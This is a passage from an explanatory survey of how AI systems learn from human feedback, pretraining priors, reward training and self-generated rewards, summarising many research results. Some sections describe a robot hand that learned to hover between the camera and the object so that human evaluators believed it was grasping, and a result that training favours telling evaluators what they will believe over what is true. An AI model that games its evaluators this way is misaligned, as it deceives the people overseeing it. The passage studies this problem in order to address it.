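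The theorem shows that a learner cannot derive the missing assumptions from behaviour, but they may not be hard to supply. Suppose an engineer builds in the assumption that people usually do better by their own standards than most alternatives would. That rules out the interpretations in which Ana wants nothing or always does the worst thing, but not the one in which she wants exactly what she does, including pressing the snooze button. To rule that out, the engineer might add the assumption that people care more about results than about pressing buttons. Two rough assumptions like these would exclude all three pairs in the table, though they would still leave plenty of uncertainty.

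A learner can also get the assumptions it needs from the behaviour of people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The alternative is to commit to one theory of how people behave. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the theory is false, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

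*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested how well models can infer an agent's motivations and beliefs from its decisions. It used hundreds of thousands of decisions made by controlled artificial agents with known profiles, not by people. The models identified the agents' motivations with 98% to 100% accuracy, but were only 34.0% accurate in identifying their belief systems, meaning how the agents interpreted their objectives.

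### What the evaluator believes happened

People respond to what they think the learner did, which is not always what it did. In one well-known example, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes crediting feedback to the evaluator's beliefs. It describes each episode by the strength of various features, such as "the hand grasps the object". The evaluator sees only part of the episode, forms beliefs about the features and gives a score that depends on those beliefs. In a simple case, the score is

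score = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …

where vᵢ is how much the evaluator values feature i and bᵢ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present.

Suppose the two features are "grasping" and "hovering". In one clip, filmed from the side, the hand really grasps the object, and the evaluator is certain of it and gives 10 points. In the other, the hand hovers in front of the camera. The evaluator thinks it is 90% likely to be grasping and gives 9 points. A learner that credits scores to what really happened will conclude that hovering is worth 9. A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs has two equations:

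10 = 1 × v₁ + 0 × v₂

9 = 0.9 × v₁ + 0.1 × v₂

The only solution is that grasping is worth 10 and hovering is worth 0. But with clips from only the misleading camera, the learner would have just the second equation, which also fits an evaluator who values both at 9. The 2025 paper shows exactly which ambiguity remains in general and when it disappears. These results assume that the learner knows everything about how the evaluator forms beliefs and gives feedback except the evaluator's values. That is a lot to know in advance, so the paper also introduces "belief model covering", which relies less on an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. It suggests adapting foundation models (large pretrained models) and using their internal representations to mimic evaluators' beliefs.

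Greater ability can also make misleading feedback more harmful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that tells an evaluator whether code is correct, where the evaluator is sometimes wrong about the code. It proves that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way. Training favours saying what the evaluator will believe over saying what is true, because it earns better feedback. Knowing more about people helps an agent interpret their feedback, but it also helps the agent predict what will fool them.

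### Teaching a backflip

Human feedback can train a network that starts from random parameters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, or that the two were equally good or could not be compared. One network learned to predict the person's choices by giving each moment of a clip a reward. Another network, the robot's policy, learned by reinforcement to increase the predicted reward.

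The human model was a formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the chance that the person prefers the first is

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. When R₁ is 2 points higher than R₂, the formula gives a probability of 0.88, which random answers lower to 0.84. The model never gives a probability above 0.95, however large the difference, and this limits the effect of a careless answer. The model doesn't account for consistent mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this type, warns that ignoring the type of a teacher's irrationality could lead to poor inferences.

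The first clips came from an untrained policy, so the robot was just flailing. Two clips of flailing can still differ in how far the robot tips backwards, and a person picturing a backflip can choose between them. This is strong evidence against the idea that a learner must know a lot before human feedback is useful. But the designers had already met the five requirements through the way they built the system. The software matched each answer with its clips, the reward network could represent a wide range of goals, the formula served as a model of the human, the policy kept producing new behaviour, and the learning rule made the robot pursue the reward that the network predicted.

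The comparisons also carried very little information. Ignoring ties, each contains at most one bit, so 900 of them hold at most about as much as a hundred characters of plain text. The person indicated what to aim for, and the robot learned how to move by practising in the simulator.

Results were poor when all the comparisons came at the start of training, because the reward network had been trained only on early behaviour and captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. Clips could also be too short to judge, which Christiano and colleagues suggest as a reason their agent never learned to beat the first level of another game, Qbert, from real human feedback.

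### Exploring before asking

Later work made the first questions more useful. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, argue that clips of a random policy show little variety and little coherent behaviour, so teachers find them hard to judge. Their robots therefore explore before anyone gives feedback. During this stage a robot's intrinsic reward is

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where s is its current state and sₖ is the k-th most similar state in its records. States unlike anything in the records earn more, so the robot learns to move in many different ways. After 10,000 steps of this, it starts to show the teacher pairs of clips.

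With PEBBLE, 50 comparisons were enough to teach a backflip, down from 900. Exploration accounts for only part of that improvement, because PEBBLE also reuses old experience more efficiently by recalculating its rewards whenever the reward network changes. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues used 1,400 comparisons to train a four-legged robot to walk. Recalculating old rewards helped a good deal, and exploring first helped further. Adding the exploration stage to a version of the 2017 method also improved its results on two of three walking tasks. In most of these tests, a program replaced the human teacher and chose whichever clip scored higher on the task's true reward.

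The exploration helps because a teacher can say more about a robot that does recognisable things. It gives the robot no information about people or what they want, so feedback was limited at first partly by the teacher's ability to interpret what the robot was doing.

Several successors keep this order. *SENIOR* (2025) begins with unsupervised exploration, then picks clips that are easy for a person to compare. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) adopts PEBBLE's first stage because nothing guides the policy until the reward model is trained. In *LEMUR* (2026), the agent explores, then asks several teachers about different objectives. But a separate exploration stage may not be essential. *UBP2* (2026) learns the reward with no earlier experience or pretrained models, and uses its uncertainty to decide where to explore while it learns.

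A teacher can misunderstand a learner's exploration. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed 816 statements by people who had watched reinforcement learners, and found that they often mistook exploration for randomness or a failure to learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". A teacher who thinks this may correct a problem that doesn't exist. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) gives the learner a model of what its teacher believes it has learned. In a card-sorting task, if the teacher seems to assume that the learner already knows the rule, the learner can reply that the rule could still be about how the shapes are filled in.

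### Knowing what to ask

A learner that already has useful concepts can choose better questions. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) studied a problem like the robot's blue ball. If all the training examples are red squares or blue circles, the labels might depend on colour or on shape, and the label of a blue square would show which. In the study, image models chose the pictures they were least confident about for a person to label next.

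In one test, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95% of the birds in the training pictures appeared against the matching background, so it could learn to recognise water instead of birds. A model pretrained on a large collection of photographs tended to select the mismatched pictures for labelling, such as a landbird on water, though nobody had specified that backgrounds were a problem. When the pictures were chosen at random instead, the same model needed five times as many labels. On the other datasets, random choice needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many.

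Models that started with random parameters learned no better when they chose which pictures to have labeled than when the pictures were picked at random, and sometimes they learned worse. Tamkin and colleagues found a likely reason. A simple linear rule could separate the types of bird and background much more accurately using the pretrained networks' internal representations than using the untrained ones'. An untrained model's uncertainty doesn't correspond to any meaningful difference between the pictures, so asking about the pictures it is least sure of is no better than asking at random. The untrained models could still learn from the labels they received, so this is evidence only about whether a model can choose good questions.

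In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models a similar problem in words. Each sentence had two features that might determine its label, such as the animal and the outdoor location in "The duck is in the canyon." With up to 20 labelled examples to learn from, the best models matched or beat the human participants. These models were large and trained on human feedback, and neither size nor feedback was enough alone. All of them did much worse than an ideal Bayesian learner, which would get every answer right as soon as the examples showed which feature determined the label.

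In one version, people saw only two labelled examples and an instruction with the key word missing. The examples fitted two rules equally well, so people should have been right about half the time. When the hidden rule was whether a sentence contained a negation, they were right every time, evidently because "not" struck all of them as the thing that mattered. The models showed no such preference. A person who wrote those examples with negation in mind could easily have conveyed the rule to another person.

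## How far training on human data can replace built-in priors

The people who settled on negation shared a sense of what usually matters in a sentence, and nobody had to explain it to them. A language model can pick up much of this sense, along with many facts and skills, by learning to predict what people write. If this works well enough, designers may be able to train a general-purpose network on human text instead of building assumptions about the world into it.

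### Text prediction as a source of priors

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token xₜ, given the tokens before it. Suppose a story reads "The van hit the child, and the driver was", and the next word is "horrified". A model that has captured only how common each word is may give "delighted" a higher probability. One that has captured how people react to accidents will predict much better. Nobody asks the model for that knowledge, but having it lowers the loss.

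Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer, so a base model has a prior over every possible answer to a question. Later training can build on this prior in a way that resembles Bayes' rule. Developers often reward a model for good answers and penalise it for drifting away from the model it started as. If R(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

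π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to y. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The reward then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model was right one time in a thousand, the ideal result is right 96% of the time. If it was right one time in a billion, the ideal result is right about once in 45,000 tries. In practice the second model would probably not get even that far, because training can reward only answers that the model actually produces.

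Text prediction also supplies much of what the toy-fetching robot needed before praise could teach it anything.

| What the robot needed | What predicting text supplies |
|---|---|
| Perception of the feedback and what it is about | An ability to link "the second step is wrong" to the second step |
| Hypotheses that include what the person means | Representations of most things that people have words for |
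| A human model | Patterns in how people praise, complain, joke and make mistakes |
| Behaviour varied enough to compare | Many different, recognisable answers to the same question |
| A built-in tendency to change in response | Nothing reliable |

A base model therefore starts out assigning low probability to most of the odd hypotheses. If someone replies "shorter, please", it treats "they want fewer vowels" as an unlikely meaning. But it has learned about writers in general, and the person giving the feedback may be unusual.

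A base model needs more than training on human text to acquire a tendency to change in response to correction. After "That's wrong, try again", it may continue with a better answer or with another person joining the argument, because both happen on web forums. Developers add the tendency by training the model to follow instructions, or by using a learning rule that updates it based on people's ratings.

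### Measuring the substitution

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues measured how much training data pretraining can replace. They took models pretrained on English text and trained them further on Python code. They then calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well if it had started from random parameters. They called this amount the effective data transferred. For example, if a pretrained model does as well after a million characters of Python as a model trained from scratch does after 50 million, the effective data transferred is 49 million characters.

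As long as Python was scarce, the amount followed a simple rule:

effective data transferred = k × D^0.18 × N^0.38

where D is the amount of Python, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. A model ten times as large therefore got about 2.4 times as much out of pretraining, while ten times as much Python raised the figure only 1.5 times. When Python was plentiful, pretraining could make small models slightly worse, as if their parameters had set in a shape that further training could not fully undo. A prior from human text can get in the way like any other.

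Aghajanyan and colleagues had asked in 2020 how many numbers training needs to adjust once a model has pretrained. They froze the pretrained parameters θ₀ and trained only a short list of numbers z, which a fixed random matrix P spread across the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

RoBERTa has hundreds of millions of parameters, but adjusting about 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of its usual performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same. Longer pretraining reduced this number, and larger models tended to need fewer. This shows how little training has to change in the model. It doesn't show that a few examples are enough, because the training set still had several thousand labelled pairs.

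In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use.

Later work supports a weaker version of this claim. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues scored models on tests with objective answers instead of by people's preferences, and found that scores kept rising as a power law in the number of examples. But *LIMO* (2025) found that about 800 worked solutions could make a 32-billion-parameter model strong at competition mathematics when its pretraining had included a lot of mathematics. The number of examples a model needs depends on what its pretraining covered, so 1,000 will not be the right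 number for every model.

### Rewards without worked solutions

A sharper test is to give a base model only rewards, with no worked examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters that was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program then rewarded answers that matched the known solution or code that passed test cases. Researchers call a reward based on an automatic check a verifiable reward. The model also received a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

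The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although nobody had shown it how during this stage of training.

The rewards carried very little information compared with the pretraining text. Training on the rewards took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers, and each grade was little more than a yes or no. Pretraining had used about 2.8 million tokens of text for each grade.

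Guo and colleagues credit the pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, with letting the model produce plausible candidate solutions for the rewards to select from. They also note that some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up reasoning from other systems.

To test whether the model had just copied the style of earlier reasoning models, the researchers repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. Copying from reasoning models is therefore an unlikely explanation of the gain, but the model's pretraining still included human mathematics.

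### Habits that make rewards useful

Two base models can score equally badly on a task and still improve by very different amounts when trained with the same rewards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two models of about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

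Before the reward training, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that these habits explained Qwen's advantage, so they gave Llama a few example solutions that used them and then repeated the reward training. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left Llama's score at 30% to 35%, so the extra length did not cause the improvement.

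One version used only example solutions that reached the wrong answer, and these worked just as well. Llama evidently needed ways of searching that would sometimes succeed, but not correct solutions to copy, since the game's checker could identify which answers were correct.

After Llama had seen examples of all four habits, reward training kept the ones that earned reward. Checking and backtracking increased, while working backwards and setting intermediate goals declined. The human-like examples served as a prior over methods, which reward training then revised.

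A model can also learn such habits from ordinary documents. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed these habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. A control set of pages with few of these habits did not have this effect.

### New abilities or better odds

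If training with rewards only selects among things a base model can already do, the human text that the model learned from limits what such training can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this limit by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

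Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and reward training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because the researchers found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 of the hardest problems that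 the base model could solve in one set.

They also found that the base model gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, as it did to its own more typical ones. They concluded that rewards had made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning. The probability comparison used only two problems, so it is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Whether a base model could already solve a problem is also a matter of degree, because even an untrained network could produce any solution given enough attempts. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 2¹³⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Suppose, generously, that 2³⁰⁰ of them are correct solutions. A network that picks tokens evenly would find one about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, so its success rate would have to double about 1,000 times to approach certainty. If pretraining produces a base model that succeeds once in 256 tries,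 it has supplied 992 of those doublings, leaving eight for training with rewards. By this count, pretraining accounts for nearly all the improvement, even when rewards make the difference between a useless model and a useful one.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found conditions under which rewards do extend what a model can solve. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on program-generated arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further reward training improved first attempts on such problems but did not raise pass@128, which agrees with Yue's result.

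When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points. It rose both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Rewarding problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues saw no expansion in what their models could solve because ordinary mathematics and programming tests use material that pretraining has already covered heavily.

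If there is a limit to what AI systems can achieve by training on human data, it evidently lies beyond what people have already written. AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, including the ones that Lean verified in late 2026.

### When the parts are there but the whole is missing

A model can have every skill a task requires and still fail to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Three small language models learned to perform each operation perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 test problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

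Reward training did not improve two of the three models. The third went from 0% to 48%, but Qu checked its records and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before the rewards began. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reward training to build on, as in the calculation about proofs with 20 steps.

A few demonstrations could also provide the first successes. For one of the models that had failed, 100 examples of mixed operations raised the success rate from zero to 6%, and the same reward training then raised it to 45%.

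Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this approach on competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with rewards. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. This partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the ceiling rose. But a teacher supplied the step that the rewards could not reach, so the result does not show that rewards alone would have raised the ceiling.

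Training on demonstrations can also work better than training on rewards. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with rewards alone, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same kind of model scored 72.6% after training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

### How much exposure is enough

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little pretraining on a setting can be enough before reward training. The same arithmetic can appear in different settings, such as a story about animals in a zoo or one about teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of every length from one setting and varying amounts of only the simplest problems from another. Reward training then covered both settings equally.

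Training with rewards did not transfer the model's skill to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, the skill transferred, even to problems with 20 operations. The pretraining text only had to show the new setting's basic terms and relations, not long solutions. But 1% of these models' pretraining data is about 100 million tokens, which is more than people have written on many specialised subjects.

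A program generated the stories, so a prior of this type does not have to come from human prose. But people wrote that program and chose which relations it would include.

A model's current score is a poor guide to whether it has trained on enough human data for rewards to help. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-2, whose developers released copies from throughout its training. Two of these copies each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also applied rewards to unfinished base models and, according to Qu, found substantial improvement fairly early in pretraining. So rewards can help a base model before its pretraining is complete, but only once it has passed some threshold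 that may not show in its test score.

### One problem, and random rewards

In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its accuracy on a standard test of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on 1,200 problems. Accuracy on the test problems kept rising even after the model was solving the sail problem almost every time.

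Training on one problem about a sail cannot teach a model algebra and geometry. Much of the improvement of 37.6 percentage points came from putting answers in the required form, and Wang and colleagues attribute only 8.6 points to anything else. That is still a large gain for one problem. The most likely explanation is that training made the model more consistent in using abilities it already had.

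In *Spurious Rewards*, published the same year, Shao and colleagues removed the correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model of the same family, with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on the same 500 problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |

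The same rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models. In theory, a random reward should have no average effect on a policy gradient, for the same reason as a constant one. But the usual training method departs from the pure formula by limiting how much a token's probability can grow in one round, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 can then rise only to 0.024, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Shao and colleagues conjectured that this uneven limit strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing a short program without running it, and it is more accurate when it writes one. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers that used this method rose from 65% to over 90%.

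Other researchers suspect that Qwen gains from incorrect rewards because it has memorised test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen could complete many of these problems after seeing only their opening words, and that on newly generated arithmetic only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved when rewarded for incorrect answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which showed no signs of having memorised the problems, did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. Random rewards also do less harm to an accurate model, because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

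Mao and colleagues have evidence that neither memorization nor the quality of the answers fully explains the gains from training with random rewards. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and a later one trained on 5 billion more tokens of carefully selected text. They trained both copies on the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

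They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training without questions or correct answers could apparently still strengthen the model's way of doing mathematics, as long as something prompted it to do mathematics.

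The most striking results in this study come from the best of many runs, and picking the best run requires an answer key. Answers from the earlier copy raised the later copy's score from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Random rewards change a model in ways unrelated to correctness, but keeping the run that scores best on a test selects for correctness.

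These experiments are strong evidence that a gain during reward training need not come from information in the rewards. They don't show that a system can do without a standard for judging answers. The random rewards did not favour correct answers, and the researchers could tell that the model had improved only because they had the correct answers. The experiments also don't suggest that random rewards would help an untrained network, which has no mathematical habits to strengthen. Even correct rewards did little for the earliest copies of OLMo-2 that Mao and colleagues tested.

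### Where human data fall short

Human text can replace specific knowledge that designers would otherwise have to build in, but only if the network can already learn from text. No amount of text would teach the two-input network the sensible rule about the child and the van, and a network with no preference between simple and irregular functions would learn almost nothing general from a library. Size also matters. Guo and colleagues first tried their reward training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which gave long, repetitive answers and did not improve on AIME, while models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. But they later succeeded with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, so the text a model is trained on can partly make up for its small size.

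A predictor also learns people's mistakes. If 30% of writers repeat a false claim in some context, the best prediction gives that claim a probability of 30%. Rewards can correct such mistakes where answers can be checked automatically, and human examples can then limit the model. Guo and colleagues note that people's written solutions often leave out the steps where they check and reconsider. They trained a version of their model on thousands of examples in a more readable, conversational style before applying rewards. It scored 71.7% on following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, which was trained without these examples, but only 59.0% on the AIME math test, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. They attribute the lower AIME score to the small number of examples.

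Training on human data is also limited by what people leave out. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical text and found that checking and backtracking were uncommon even there. Mathematicians publish the proof that worked and discard their failed attempts. Much practical skill is missing too, because few people write down things like what happens after each wrong click on a booking website.

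An agent can collect some of that missing experience itself. In October 2025, *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, by researchers at Meta and Ohio State University, described a method for settings where rewards are missing or hard to use. The agent starts from recordings of an expert doing a task. At each step, it also tries some actions the expert did not take and observes the results. It then trains either to predict those results or on explanations it writes of why the expert's action was better. Both versions improved agents in a range of simulated environments and gave later training with rewards a better starting point. The method still relies on people for the assumption that the expert chose well.

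Finally, a model can represent a human judgement without acting on it. DeepSeek's safety system sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, with instructions for deciding whether to withdraw the answer. Guo and colleagues report that, on DeepSeek's own safety test, 17.6% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were unsafe without this system and 5.3% with it. When users tried to trick the model into giving unsafe answers, the figures were 36.4% and 2.3%. Keyword filters and a detailed prompt helped with the review, and judging an answer may be easier than writing one. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 could recognise as unsafe many answers it had just written.

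## Whether a trained model can supply its own evaluation

A model that can recognise some of its own answers as unsafe can already evaluate its work to some extent. If it could grade all its work this way, developers would need no answer keys or human raters after pretraining. Researchers have tried several ways of getting a reward from a model's own outputs. These rewards are intrinsic, like curiosity rewards, but they can draw on the great deal of human judgement a model absorbs in pretraining.

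### Voting on the answer

The simplest method is to hold a vote. In *TTRL* (2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", a pretrained model trains on questions that have no answer key:

1. The model answers the same question many times.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. Each attempt that gave this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. The learning rule makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process starts again with the updated model.

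Suppose a question has two options and the model answers it nine times, each time with probability p of being right. The chance that the majority is right follows from a formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

where k runs from 5 to 9, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the nine answers are right.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of nine is right |
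|---|---|
| 30% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 90.1% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often, so a model that is right 60% of the time is trained on fairly good votes, and one that is right 40% of the time is trained on bad ones. Training widens the difference. If it moves the first model from 60% to 70% and the second from 40% to 30%, their next votes will be right 90.1% and 9.9% of the time, respectively.

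Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can raise its score. Take a test of 100 two-answer questions, where the model has a 60% chance of being right on 70 of them and a 40% chance on the other 30. It scores 54 on average. If it trains until it always gives its favoured answer, it will score 70, but it will get the other 30 wrong every time. If it instead started with a 60% chance on only 30 questions and a 40% chance on the other 70, the same training would lower its average score from 46 to 30. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1 whether or not it is true.

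The models in *TTRL* did almost as well as models trained on the correct answers. They also did better than the majority votes they started from, probably because methods that training reinforced on some questions helped with others.

### Confidence and consistency

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is the model's confidence. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread:

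confidence = Σ (1/V) log₂ [(1/V) / p(v)]

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. The reward for an answer is the average score over its tokens. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, a 60–40 split scores about 0.03 bits and a 90–10 split about 0.74. The score is the same whichever token has the 90%.

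Intuitor matched training with correct answers on mathematics, and sometimes carried over better to other tasks, such as writing code.

A model's judgements can also be checked against one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model first labels a whole set of examples, for instance by marking solutions to problems as correct or incorrect. A program resolves contradictions between the labels, then splits the examples into several parts. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the labels from all the other parts and relabels that part. Labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest tend to change. After several rounds, the model trains on the resulting labels.

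Consistency alone cannot determine which answers should be labelled "correct" and which "incorrect". Swapping every label would leave the set equally consistent, much as Ana's alarm and snooze button fitted both a goal and its opposite. The model's first labels, which come from pretraining, determine which of the two versions it settles on. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that methods of this type have performed as well as training on correct labels. It classes the whole process as semi-supervised because the consistency step needs no labels but relies on the pretrained model as its prior.

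### Judging by written principles

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers against a list of written principles. A principle might be to prefer the less harmful of two answers. The model first criticised and rewrote its answers using the principles, and was trained on the rewritten versions. It then compared pairs of answers, and a second network learned to predict its choices. This second network supplied the reward, as in the backflip experiment. Human raters still compared answers for helpfulness.

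Later methods still relied on a written standard. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, a model learns to reason about the text of a safety policy, and another model with access to the policy grades its answers. In Anthropic's later constitution for Claude, a much larger share of the text explains the reasons behind the guidance.

A few pages of principles can replace many thousands of human ratings, but people write the principles. The model also learns what counts as "harmful" from human text and, in Anthropic's method, from earlier human feedback. Written principles work only on a model that can already read, and the language channel that Turing wanted for his child machine has the same limit.

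### Sharpening

A model can improve without any new information about which answers are right. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains this as sharpening, in which the model shifts towards the responses it scores most highly itself, such as those it gives the highest probability. Performance improves if those responses are also the best ones.

A model does not automatically give its own highest-scoring response, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with "Let" 60% of the time and with "First" 40% of the time. "Let" has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. "First" has only one, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A model that picks the most likely token at each step will start with "Let" and miss its most probable answer. When answers are hundreds of tokens long, finding the most probable one could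 take an enormous search. Self-training does some of this search in advance and stores the result in the parameters, so the model seems to have learned something that was, in a sense, already implicit in its probabilities.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared many rewards of this kind and showed that they all tend to sharpen the model's starting preferences. The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the reward multiplied the odds of an answer by about 22,000. If the voted answer earned that reward and started with a probability of 60%, its probability would rise to 99.997%. If the other answer was correct, the probability of the correct answer would fall from 40% to 0.003%.

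An untrained network also has biases that training can amplify. For example, an untrained transformer ranks one token first far more often than chance, and training it by majority vote would make it produce that token every time.

### Collapse

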